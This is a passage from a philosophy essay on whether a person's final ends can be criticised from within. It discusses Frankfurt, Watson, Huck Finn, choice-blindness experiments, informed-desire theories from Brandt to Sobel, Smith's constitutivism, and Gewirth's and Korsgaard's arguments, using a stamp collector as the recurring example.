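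The unwilling addict is a clear example of internal criticism because he rejects his craving by his own standard. There is no such basis for criticising the willing addict, who endorses his craving. Frankfurt adds that second-order volitions need not express a moral view, and that people may form them capriciously and without serious thought.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order volition should represent the agent's own standpoint, since it is only another desire. If a man's desires conflict, adding another adds to the conflict without settling it, and he might be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins as the wanton is to which first-order desire wins. A third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and said that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher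 orders, so that no further question arises. Watson found this either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment, rather than the order of the desire, is what makes the desire the agent's own. He pointed out that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and usually do.

Watson's own proposal distinguishes wanting from valuing. A mother whose baby won't stop screaming in the bath may have a sudden urge to drown it. She gives drowning the baby no value at all, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. Her values give her grounds to condemn the urge. By "values" Watson means the ends and principles that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. Guilt is not a reliable guide to a person's values, since a man raised to believe that divorce is wicked may recoil from it while seeing no justification for staying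 married. Like Hutcheson and Street, Watson holds that nobody can step outside all her values at once.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces the reply Frankfurt developed over several years and papers. Frankfurt conceded that his remark about commitment had been "terribly obscure" and offered an analogy with arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum could go on checking it for ever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she has no conflicting results and expects none. Similarly, a person who decides without conflict or doubt which desire she wants to act on makes that desire fully her own. Frankfurt called this condition wholeheartedness. In 1992 he explained it as a kind of satisfaction, meaning the absence of any tendency to change one's state. Because satisfaction is not a further desire, it doesn't need endorsing.

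This stops the regress, but the analogy helps Frankfurt less than it seems to. A sum has a right answer, and a careful person's lack of doubt is some evidence that she has found it. On Frankfurt's view there is no right answer about which desires to have, so a lack of doubt can't be evidence that she has found one. She might just be incurious or tired. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) objects that we also need to know how a person came to be satisfied. Peeters recounts a different worry, raised by David Velleman, about Freud's patient the "Rat Man", who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks he became ill because he disowned the hatred, and disowning one side of a conflict is roughly what Frankfurt prescribes. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, which identification doesn't require. Barros would end the regress by treating the agent as the coherent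 set of her values, but that returns us to the Humean test.

Frankfurt later asked for less. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005) holds that we make our desires our own by accepting them, even "in weary resignation". Frankfurt also argues there that nothing is important in itself. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so we must already know which differences are important, and this regress ends only in what somebody cares about. A person therefore has to find out what she does care about before she can ask what she should care about. Final ends come from love, which creates reasons but isn't based on any. Frankfurt did think that a man who really preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would be crazy, though the defect would be in his will rather than his reasoning. A wholehearted love of stamps hardly seems crazy in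 that way. So people who are divided against themselves can fail the test, but the willing addict and the contented stamp collector pass it.

### When the considered judgement is the worse one

Reflection may endorse too much, but it can also reject the wrong thing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He resolves to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. But when two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on his raft, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he puts this down to weakness.

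Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), described the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy fortunately won. He compared it with the case of Heinrich Himmler, who on Bennett's reading felt some sympathy for his victims but overcame it on principle. Bennett thought we should use our sympathies to check our principles, though we shouldn't always follow them. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. In her view, weeks of talking with Jim about his hopes and fears have led Huck to see him as a person, and Huck's reluctance comes from that perception rather than from blind impulse, even though he can't state it as a reason.

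Someone who believes in reflective endorsement can fairly reply that Huck hasn't reflected nearly enough. He has consulted his conscience without asking where it came from. If he did ask, he would find that slaveholders had taught him a morality that protected their property, which is the kind of discovery that was meant to unsettle Mandeville's readers. We are also using our own moral standard when we call Huck's judgement the worse one, and his case doesn't yet show that it was worse by his.

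Arpaly gives another example in a 2000 paper about acting rationally against one's best judgement. Emily has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the programme, she becomes restless and sad. Her feelings respond to facts that, given her own beliefs and desires, are good reasons for her to leave, but she doesn't see this. One day she quits on an impulse and calls herself lazy. Arpaly argues that Emily acted more rationally than she would have by sticking to her judgement. If that is right, an agent's considered verdict can conflict with her own standpoint, and criticism that starts from the verdict will sometimes support the wrong choice.

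Hilary Kornblith makes the general case in *On Reflection* (2012). Philosophers propose reflection as a check on our unreflective beliefs and desires because these can go wrong. But reflecting only produces more beliefs and attitudes, through psychological processes that can also go wrong. If a desire needs endorsing because it might be faulty, so does the endorsement, and if the endorsement can stand without support, it is hard to see why the desire couldn't. This is Watson's regress again, applied to whether attitudes are reliable rather than whether they are the agent's own. Kornblith also thinks the psychological evidence shows that reflection often makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

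### Stockings and photographs

Much of the evidence on self-knowledge builds on *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it.

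Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues went further in 2005 by getting people to explain choices they had not made. They showed each of 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials per participant, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed immediately in 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when everyone who later claimed to have suspected something was included. The others defended the choice, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

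A preference between two strangers' faces is a minor end, but the same group found a similar effect with moral opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When asked to explain their positions, 69 per cent missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. In another experiment, published in 2014, people who had been given the face they had not chosen tended to prefer it when they chose again.

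Other work is more encouraging. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. If they went along the row comparing each pair with the last, and slightly favoured the later one, then they did choose by quality, and position only influenced their judgement of it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013 but had a trained interviewer help some participants describe how they had made their choice. Those participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases.

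These results don't refute the philosophers' views, since Korsgaard denies that introspection gives us certain knowledge of ourselves, and Frankfurt allows that people can be mistaken or deceived about their first-order or second-order desires. The results matter more for anyone who wants to carry out the test, because the motive a person endorses may not be the one she acts on. Suppose the lawyer asks whether she can endorse suppressing the will for the sake of medical research, decides that she can, and burns it, when what actually moved her was dislike of the nephew.

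These findings also damage Hume's test more than Frankfurt's account. Frankfurt cares whether a person accepts a desire now, not how she came by it, so he need not worry that people grow attached to choices they were tricked into defending. Hume's test depends on a true account of where our attitudes come from, and people who sincerely invent such accounts may approve of a history that never happened. We could require an end to survive reflection that gets the facts right, but then the agent's actual scrutiny would no longer settle the matter. The test would depend on the verdict she would reach if she knew things she doesn't know, and a collector who has examined her passion for stamps and is at peace with it could fail without ever finding out.

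## Idealised endorsement: what the agent would want if informed and rational

People can endorse an end sincerely, after as much reflection as they can manage, and still be wrong about what they are endorsing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage is bound to fail. People can also lack desires for things they would like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, although he would love it if he tried it.

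A natural remedy is to ask what the same person would want if she knew more and reasoned without mistakes. The critic still can't replace her values with his own, because the improved person starts with her desires, and the idealisation directly changes only her knowledge and reasoning. That also helps explain why she should take an interest in the result. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls the attraction of linking a person's good to her motivations undeniable, though he rejects the theories that try to secure the link this way.

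### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. To test a desire, you repeatedly think about the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Nobody may praise you or tell you what you ought to want, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the result. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and irrational if it would fade.

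Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning. He thought that many desires grow out of associations formed in childhood, and that this process can go wrong. A child may pick up a desire from her parents that her own experience would never have given her, or come to want something too much because she once had to go without it.

The stamp collector seems a good candidate for the therapy, if her passion does go back to her efforts to get her father's attention. Suppose she spends part of each evening picturing the facts: her father is dead, no stamp will get his attention, and the albums stay shut for most of the year. If after some months she has stopped opening the auction catalogues, her love of stamps was irrational by Brandt's standard. But if she still wants every stamp in the world, it was rational, because Brandt accepted that a desire that won't fade is not irrational, however it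 began.

This makes the verdict depend on accidents of her upbringing. Animals rewarded only occasionally during training tend to keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. So the collector's desire might survive the therapy if her father noticed her stamps only now and then, but might fade if he had noticed them more often. It is hard to see why that should make the first desire more rational than the second. Adrian Piper, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, argues that the therapy separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is a different distinction. Brandt could reply that he was deliberately reforming the word "rational", not reporting its ordinary meaning. But then the collector can ask why she should care whether her desires are rational in the new sense.

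Peter Railton noticed a different problem. A fully informed person's desires would suit her own situation, not yours. She would have no reason to seek information, for example, because she already has it, but you might need to. In two 1986 papers, Railton therefore asked what your informed self would want *you* to want, given your actual position. Like Frankfurt's hierarchy, this test involves desires about desires, but the higher desires belong to an improved version of you. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

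In Railton's test, the collector's informed counterpart knows where every stamp is and what it would be like to play in a string quartet or bring up a child. If this knowledge gives the counterpart no new desires, she wants only that the collector own as many stamps as possible, and so wants her to have whichever desires would bring that about. If dealers raise their prices when they see how badly the collector wants something, the counterpart will want her to care about stamps a little less. The odd result is that her passion would be too strong by this test, but only because a weaker one would get her more stamps. If learning about quartets did give the counterpart a love of music, she might want the collector to take up the cello, and a critic would have grounds for criticising the collector's ends. But which of these would happen depends, as it did with Brandt, on how the collector's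 mind happens to respond to information.

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), objected that dwelling on the facts can distort a person's desires as easily as it can correct them. Someone who vividly pictured what was happening inside her fellow diners' stomachs might never want to eat in company again. An honest civil servant who dwelt on everything that bribes could buy him might start taking them. Both would be thinking only about truths, but few people would conclude that the diner had discovered something wrong with eating in company, or that the civil servant's honesty had been irrational.

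Railton's version helps a little, because a counterpart who had lost her own appetite could still want the actual woman to go on enjoying dinner with her friends. But a counterpart corrupted by the thought of money might well want the actual civil servant to take the bribe. We could instead require him to picture his colleagues' contempt and the cheated public as vividly as the yacht. But no amount of attention is neutral, and deciding how much each fact deserves requires a view about how much it matters, which the test was supposed to give us.

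### Can one mind compare all the lives it might lead?

These theories also assume that a fully informed version of the agent is possible. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that it isn't, or at least that nobody has explained how it could be. To compare the lives open to the agent, the informed version needs to know what each would be like from the inside, and it seems that a description won't always provide that. Living the lives one after another wouldn't always work either, because some experiences are available only to people who haven't had others. Someone who has kissed people in earlier lives can't find out what a first kiss would be like for somebody who had never kissed anyone.

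One could wipe the idealised agent's memory after each life, so that she meets everything fresh. But each life might leave her with a different verdict, and these would have to be combined somehow. If she gets all her memories back at the end and then judges, she does so as someone who remembers thousands of childhoods, and it isn't obvious why her preferences should have authority over a person who has had only one childhood. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's suggestion that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

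Rosati (1995) raised a similar doubt about what she called the "Ideal Advisor". Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains it by contrasting choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change your tastes. But choosing between sympathetic attention to others and resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

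Rosati also argued that even if such an adviser could exist, her wishes might not matter to the person she advised. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and doesn't notice their discomfort. Her adviser must feel empathy to grasp that discomfort, and may therefore want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, she may care no more about this wish than someone who hates chocolate would care about the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it. The adviser's wishes would then fail to connect the woman's good with what she cares about, which they were supposed to do.

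Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments threaten only theories that require *all* the information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati herself allows for "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This is a sensible retreat, but Loeb pointed out that if the relevant information stops at the science of the person's own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she was born.

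Another reply is that the adviser need not rank every pair of lives. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that sets out Sobel's argument, described two people who each live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. The commenter had no trouble deciding whose life was better. Another commenter suggested that if equally well-informed versions of you would recommend different lives, neither life is better for you than the other, and a theory with that result is right.

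The baboons show that we can make some comparisons, but those needed to criticise a final end tend to be hard. To judge whether she would be better off without her passion, the collector would have to compare being the person she is with being someone else, who finds albums dull and other people interesting. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals about what sort of person to be among her motivations, so that her informed self would take them into account. That helps someone who wishes she were less obsessive, but the collector has no such wish.

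### Why improve the agent at all?

David Enoch asked the more basic question of why theories that base value on an agent's desires should appeal to improved desires at all (*Why Idealize?*, 2005). Checking your watch's battery makes sense because there is a fact about the time that the watch may get wrong. If the time simply were whatever your watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would still be right, and this reason for checking it would disappear. Enoch thinks these theories face the same problem. Improving the agent makes sense if it helps her detect what is valuable more reliably, but then things are valuable whatever she wants. If her wanting things makes them valuable, it is unclear what the improvement is for.

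These theorists could say that informed desires give more believable answers than actual ones, as with the woman and her sweetheart. Enoch replies that many different theories could be made to fit the cases, so without some further rationale the appeal to information looks ad hoc. David Lewis had pointed out that we ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before we trust our desire for it. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that we implicitly believe there are values to discover, whether or not there are any. He makes an exception for theorists who admit that they are revising ordinary thought about value. Sobel observes that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all took this approach, so the objection may not apply to its most prominent targets.

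Sobel's main answer is that Enoch has overlooked the obvious rationale for idealising. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers vary the order of the samples and have her rinse her mouth between them, so that she finds out what each flavour is really like. The facts she needs to get right are about the ice cream, and the testers don't have to believe in a correct favourite that exists apart from her liking. Likewise, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Her informed desires would be, as Sobel puts it, "more genuinely for their object", so someone who thinks that desires determine what is good for her has reason to prefer the informed ones.

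He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch had argued that they are, because theorists like Railton want a person's good to engage her as she is and not leave her alienated from it. But people who arrive in an unfamiliar town ask the locals where to eat, and a visitor would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires she formed after hearing the answer would be threateningly alien to her.

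This seems a good answer. It justifies correcting the collector's beliefs about stamps, and about music too if she prefers stamps without knowing what music is like. But it doesn't justify any other improvements, so we couldn't make her informed self kinder or more interested in people except by giving her information that happened to have that effect. Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both missed how many different roles idealisation can play in such a theory. Here it would need to guarantee that any collector would come to want something besides stamps, and information can't guarantee that.

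### Smith's ideal agent

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith identified a person's reasons with what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and argued that fully rational people would converge in their desires. Smith (2024) writes in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* that the book was wrong about what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism, and that the nature of agency offers a more promising answer. He had already developed that answer in papers from 2011 onwards, which turn the theory of the idealised agent into a form of constitutivism.

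Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for their members. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught, but no pebble is better at being a pebble than any other. Smith thinks that agents also come with such a standard, and he argues roughly as follows.

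1. An agent is something that can realise its final desires in the light of its beliefs. An ideal agent therefore has two capacities to the highest degree: to know the world it lives in, and to realise its desires there.
2. It must have them robustly. It would exercise each capacity across a wide range of circumstances, including ones in which the facts or its desires were different.
3. The two capacities can conflict. Suppose that an agent wants, for its own sake, to believe now that it is popular. To realise that desire robustly, it must believe this whether or not it is true. To know the world, its belief must depend on whether it is true.
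4. A more coherent mind is a more ideal one. The conflict would disappear if the agent had a dominant desire not to interfere with its own present capacity for knowledge, meaning a desire that overrides any others that could conflict with it. Smith can think of no other mental state that would do this equally well, so he concludes that every ideal agent has this desire.
5. An agent who arranges to deceive herself tomorrow is no more ideal than one who deceives herself today. So the ideal agent also wants to protect her later capacity for knowledge. The same goes for her capacity to realise her desires, which she would damage if she laid traps for her future self in case she changed her mind.
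6. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can affect her later ones, but she can affect other people's too, and Smith thinks it would be ad hoc to protect the first and ignore the second. So every ideal agent wants not to interfere with anyone's exercise of these capacities, and to do what she can to ensure that those who depend on her have them.

Smith also holds that something is good relative to an agent if her ideal counterpart would want it for its own sake. It follows that everyone has a reason to help and not interfere, whatever else they want. He derives more familiar duties from this. For example, a young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then can't be bothered to go has given her a false belief and caused her to act on a desire she had no chance of realising.

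The collector's ideal counterpart could still love stamps, but that love would no longer come first. She wouldn't tell an elderly dealer that a valuable album was worthless, because he would then act on a false belief. Smith thinks the desire to help extends to ensuring that everyone has access to a proper education, so the counterpart might want the actual collector to pay for a school before she bids at another auction. That would be a substantial criticism of a life devoted to stamps, and it would not depend on finding a hidden motive in the collector.

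### From her own future to other people

The argument's fourth step is already open to question. A Humean can say that we should score an agent separately for knowledge and for getting what it wants, and accept that a high score on one may mean a low score on the other. Smith replies that we should accept such a divided ideal only if no better one is available, and that his is better. But he infers that the ideal agent has a certain desire because that desire would remove the conflict, and other things might remove it too. An agent who couldn't tamper with her own beliefs would also be free of the conflict, since her desire to think herself popular would go unsatisfied.

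Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, attacks the next two steps. He asks why an ideal agent must be one that stays ideal, since a good missile blows itself up when it reaches the target rather than preserving itself for as long as possible. He suspects that Smith has chosen the picture of agency best suited to producing moral conclusions.

Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith on this point, though she isn't convinced that his project succeeds overall. Even a missile's guidance system has to keep working until its job is done, and she argues that an agent's job is never done. She thinks realising one's fundamental desires is like spending time with friends, which has no point of completion, rather than telling a joke, which ends at the punchline. People who care about their families or their health, for example, don't aim to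 finish caring about them.

That is true of most people, but Smith needs a conclusion about every agent. Suppose a second collector's only final end is to complete one set of stamps, after which nothing will matter to him. Lindeman could say that the function of agency is to realise whatever desires an agent has or may come to have, so that function outlasts any one desire. It is then less clear why the collector would be a worse agent for letting his capacities lapse once he had completed the set.

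The step from oneself to others is harder still to justify. Bukoski grants that an agent's future self and a stranger are both outside her direct control. But the future self is *her*, or at least is psychologically continuous with her, and Smith needs to explain why that difference is irrelevant. Without an explanation, Bukoski says, the symmetry looks either unmotivated or question-begging. Smith's own examples strengthen the worry. A good burglar looks after his knees so that he can go on burgling, but he doesn't have to help other burglars. If a good agent does have to help other agents, something about agency in particular must explain why.

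Lindeman finds such an explanation elsewhere in Smith's papers. Agents need each other's knowledge and cooperation to use their own capacities, so an agent who damages other people's capacities may indirectly damage her own. Lindeman argues that an ideal agent must protect even people she is unlikely to rely on, because she must have whatever she could possibly need in order to remain ideal, however unlikely she is to need it. She could end up depending on anyone, and she can't foresee whom, so only an impartial desire to help and not interfere will make her safe.

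This avoids assuming that morality is impartial, but the stranger whose capacities I protect may later rescue me or lock me in a cellar. If the first possibility gives me a reason to help, the second seems to give me a reason to hinder. Lindeman acknowledges in a note that Smith must explain the difference, and suggests that the answer may lie in the qualification that an agent need only do what is possible. That qualification doesn't obviously favour helping. We could appeal to probabilities, since most people are more useful to us free and well informed than ignorant and helpless. But then the argument supports helping those we are likely to need, and a powerful agent may not need many people.

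Bukoski also objects that, even if Smith can establish all six steps, "ideal" has changed its meaning. Smith's older theory connected a person's reasons to what she would want if she were fully *rational*, whereas the new argument describes an agent who is excellent *of its kind*, as a toaster might be. Lindeman answers that the desires that make someone excellent as an agent also protect her ability to find out what is desirable. Without them, she could reach true beliefs about it only by luck, and Smith's older theory already excluded that kind of luck by requiring the rational self to be well informed. This reply is plausible for desires that protect an agent's own thinking, but less plausible for a desire to protect a stranger's, unless the argument from dependence also succeeds.

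Enoch argues in *Constitutivism* that facts about what makes something an agent can't tell us what to do, and he applies this objection to Smith by asking why we should care about the function of agency. Smith can answer that to have a reason just is to have an ideal counterpart with the relevant desire. Enoch thinks that anyone troubled by the question won't be satisfied by being told what the word "reason" means. Lindeman replies that Smith has to explain why certain reasons apply to everybody, not make us care about them, since people can fail to care about reasons they have. This reply is fair if the aim is a theory of reasons. But the collector might agree that her ideal counterpart would pay for the school, and be as unmoved by this as Rosati's chocolate-hater is by somebody else's cravings.

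## From having any end to valuing humanity: Gewirth and Korsgaard

Smith's argument is about an ideal agent, and the collector can accept it while thinking it has no bearing on her. Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard begin instead with what she is already doing when she bids for a stamp. Both argue that anyone who pursues an end, however odd, thereby accepts a commitment that leads step by step to moral limits on what she may pursue. If either argument works, a critic can challenge the collector's ends without finding a hidden motive in her or imagining an improved version of her.

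Neither Gewirth's argument nor Korsgaard's would show that collecting stamps is a waste of a life. A stamp collector would have to set her end aside only when pursuing it required her to rob, drug or imprison someone. But someone whose end was to harm people would have to abandon it altogether, a result that the Humean test of coherence could not guarantee.

### Gewirth: from a purpose to a right

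In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth argues from the agent's point of view, so each step is a claim that she has to accept. He calls such claims "dialectically necessary". Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, explains that an agent who doesn't accept such a claim fails to understand what it is for her to be an agent. This doesn't show that the claim is true, only that she can't consistently reject it while she acts. The collector would put the argument roughly like this.

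1. I am acting for a purpose, which is to get this stamp.
2. I regard the purpose as good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to act for it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue this purpose or any other, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. (Contested.) I must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being, which means holding that other people ought not to take them from me.
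5. I must claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent therefore has the same right, and I ought to respect it.

"Freedom and well-being" covers what people need to act at all, or to have a decent chance of succeeding, whatever they are trying to do. Gewirth's list includes life, health, food and shelter, accurate information, and enough mental balance to turn wishes into behaviour.

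The fifth step needs some defence. The collector might say that she has the right because she owns the finest albums in Europe. Gewirth replies that she would then have to accept that she would lose the right if the albums burned. But by step 4 she must claim it for as long as she acts, with or without albums. Being an agent must therefore be enough to give her the right, and if it is enough for her, it is enough for every agent.

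Bernard Williams, who discussed an argument modelled on Gewirth's, did not dispute that last inference. He thought the mistake came at step 4. The collector needs her freedom, so she has a reason to resist anyone who tries to lock her up. But her needs don't automatically give her would-be jailer a reason to leave her alone, and she doesn't have to say that they do. She won't agree that people may lock her up, but refusing to agree to something is different from claiming a right against it. She could simply defend herself without talking about rights at all.

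Beyleveld thinks Williams refuted an argument of his own construction, not Gewirth's. In Beyleveld's reconstruction, the "ought" comes from the instrumental principle, not from anyone's wants. Merely because she is an agent, the collector must accept that she ought to defend whatever she needs in order to act, unless she is willing to see her ability to act damaged. A dealer called Brenda must likewise accept that she ought to defend what *she* needs. If the collector understands what agents are, she must accept that Brenda is committed to this. Beyleveld infers that the collector must regard her own agency as the reason Brenda's commitment holds. If so, the commitment has authority over the collector as well, and she must not interfere with Brenda.

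That inference looks doubtful. Anyone who can count must accept that seven and five make twelve, but her ability to count isn't what makes it true. Similarly, being an agent may oblige the collector to admit that Brenda ought to defend her own freedom, even if the collector's agency isn't why Brenda ought to. The collector also only has to admit that each agent ought to defend her own freedom. Two chess players can agree that each ought to protect her own king without either acquiring a reason to protect her opponent's.

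Beyleveld replies to a similar objection. He argues that an agent can think of herself as the particular agent she is only if she also thinks of herself as one of a class of beings who value their own purposes. That seems right, but the chess players think of themselves in both ways. Each knows that she is one player among many and that her opponent's situation is just like hers, and she still tries to checkmate her.

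### The means to any end whatever

Gewirth's third step is useful even if the fourth fails. Street argues that Kantians face a dilemma over any claim of the form "if you are an agent, you must value such-and-such". If the claim states a reason that holds whatever anyone values, it brings back the independent facts about value that Kantian constructivists wanted to do without. If it is true only because of what the word "agent" means, as it is true that parents have children, it gives nobody a reason to do anything.

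A Kantian can answer with the instrumental principle, which Street accepts. Most of its requirements lapse when you give up the end. But some means, such as being alive and having some freedom of movement, are necessary for every end, so you can't escape the requirement to secure them by switching to another end. The reason to secure them is instrumental, but it is also categorical in the sense that it doesn't depend on your having any particular desire. A Humean could reject it only by rejecting the instrumental principle.

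This seems a fair answer to the dilemma, but it may not establish much. Even someone planning suicide has a reason to stay alive until the act, so these reasons are very general but can require very little. The Kantian could try to lengthen the list of necessary means. Perhaps nobody can securely pursue any end while another person can interfere at will, in which case every agent needs something like the rule of law. But each addition depends on a more disputable view of what agents need, and each is still only a means. The collector would have a categorical reason to protect her own liberty, much as Smith's burglar looks after his knees, but she would not yet have one to protect Brenda's.

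### Korsgaard: from stepping back to practical identity

In the third of her Tanner lectures, Korsgaard starts from reflection instead of need. Other animals, she says, act on their desires without attending to the desires themselves. Human beings can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether to act on it, and she thinks the rest of her argument follows from this capacity.

1. The collector can step back from any of her desires and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
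2. While she is asking, the desire can't settle the matter by itself. To go ahead, she must take something to be a reason.
3. She takes something to be a reason by acting on a principle that she regards as expressing who she is. So she needs a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
4. She could shed most of her particular identities. But she can't shed the need to have some identity or other, because it comes from being human, which here means being a reflective animal.
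5. (Contested.) Her particular identities can give her reasons only if it matters that beings like her live up to them. So she must value her own humanity.
6. (Contested.) She must value humanity in other people too.

Most people have a jumble of practical identities. Someone may be a woman, a Catholic, a psychiatrist and somebody's friend, and each of these identities gives her reasons. Obligations come from what an identity forbids. Korsgaard points out that we can say "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" without adding an "ought", because the role already contains it. People also say they couldn't live with themselves if they did a certain thing. Korsgaard calls an obligation unconditional when violating it would make someone lose a fundamental part of her identity and she would rather be dead.

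This helps with Nagel's question about how the reflecting self finds out what its reasons are. The lawyer with two wills on her desk can ask what a lawyer, a citizen or a friend of medical research would do. But if she is all three, she may get three different answers, and Korsgaard explicitly offers no method for settling conflicts between identities.

The third step draws on Kant's account of free will. Kant held that the will is a kind of cause, and that causes work according to laws, so a free will must have a law. That law can't come from outside the will, from a desire for example, or the will would not be free. The only constraint on the law is that it has to be a law. According to Kant, this is what the categorical imperative demands when it tells us to act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that we could will to be a law.

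Korsgaard thinks Kant moved from there to morality too quickly. She therefore uses "categorical imperative" only for the requirement to act on maxims one can will as laws. The "moral law" is more specific, permitting only maxims that every rational being could accept as part of a workable system of cooperation. Kant called the community of such beings the Kingdom of Ends. Laws differ in how many people, and how much of a life, they cover. An agent whose law is to act on the desire of the moment behaves like one of Frankfurt's wantons. An agent whose law covers the interests of her whole life is an egoist. Only someone whose law covers every rational being follows the moral law, and Kant's argument about free will doesn't show that anyone has to choose that law.

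Korsgaard adapts an example from Plato to compare three maxims: keeping my weapon because I want it, keeping yours because I want it, and keeping yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. The second is bad, although it shares its purpose with the first and its action with the third, so the fault must lie in how its action and purpose fit together. In Kant's terms, the maxim has the wrong form to be a law. But Korsgaard says that whether a maxim can serve as a law depends on how the agent thinks of her identity. An egoist who asks only whether she could make a lifelong policy of keeping other people's weapons may find that she could.

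So the first four steps leave the collector free to identify only with her collecting. She can decline a cheap forgery, or get up at five for an auction, because that is what a serious collector does. Korsgaard admits that there is "still an element of relativism in the system" at this point, and the fifth step is supposed to remove it.

### Does the source of value have to be valuable?

Suppose the collector asks why it matters whether she lives up to being a collector. She might answer that without something like that she would have no reason to get out of bed. Korsgaard replies that this answer appeals to a need the collector has as a human being, not as a stamp collector, and treats that need as important. If the need weren't important, being a collector wouldn't matter either.

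Korsgaard finds the same reasoning in communitarians, who complain that liberals forget how much people need ties to a particular family, place or tradition. Anyone who argues this way is making a claim about what all human beings need and cares whether they get it, so his reason for valuing local ties now concerns human beings in general, not just his own community.

This argument builds on an older one of Kant's. When we choose something, we regard it as good. But it isn't good in itself, since we wouldn't find it good without desires or interests. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant concluded that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and so must take ourselves to be important.

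The obvious objection is that a condition of valuing something need not itself be valued. The collector may believe that she cares about stamps only because her father neglected her, without valuing his neglect. Her desires could likewise make stamps valuable for her even if she had no value herself, just as a registrar can marry a couple without being married.

Korsgaard can say that the father's neglect only caused the collector's passion, whereas the collector cites her need for an identity to justify it, and people can't justify one thing by citing another to which they attach no importance. This is a good reply to anyone who has given that justification, but the collector need not give it. Asked why it matters that she is a collector, she can say that stamps are beautiful and somebody should look after them. If she thinks their beauty would matter whether or not anyone cared, she is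 a realist about value, and Korsgaard has arguments against realism. But Street rejects realism too, and she would let the collector's justification stop at whatever the collector values. The human need for an identity would then explain why the collector has values, but it would not have to be one of the things she values.

Beyleveld accepts part of the fifth step. He agrees that in choosing a purpose, the collector must treat her own power of choice as having authority over what she does, since otherwise the purpose would not be hers. But he denies that she must value her continued existence as an agent as an end in itself. She exercises her power of choice whenever she sets an end, including if she chooses to end her life. Kant thought that respect for one's own humanity ruled out suicide for self-regarding purposes, whereas Korsgaard allows that there can be good reasons for it, so her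 view is close to Beyleveld's on this point. Beyleveld's conclusion is more modest and easier to defend, but the collector can treat her power of choice as authoritative and still choose to collect stamps.

### From my humanity to yours

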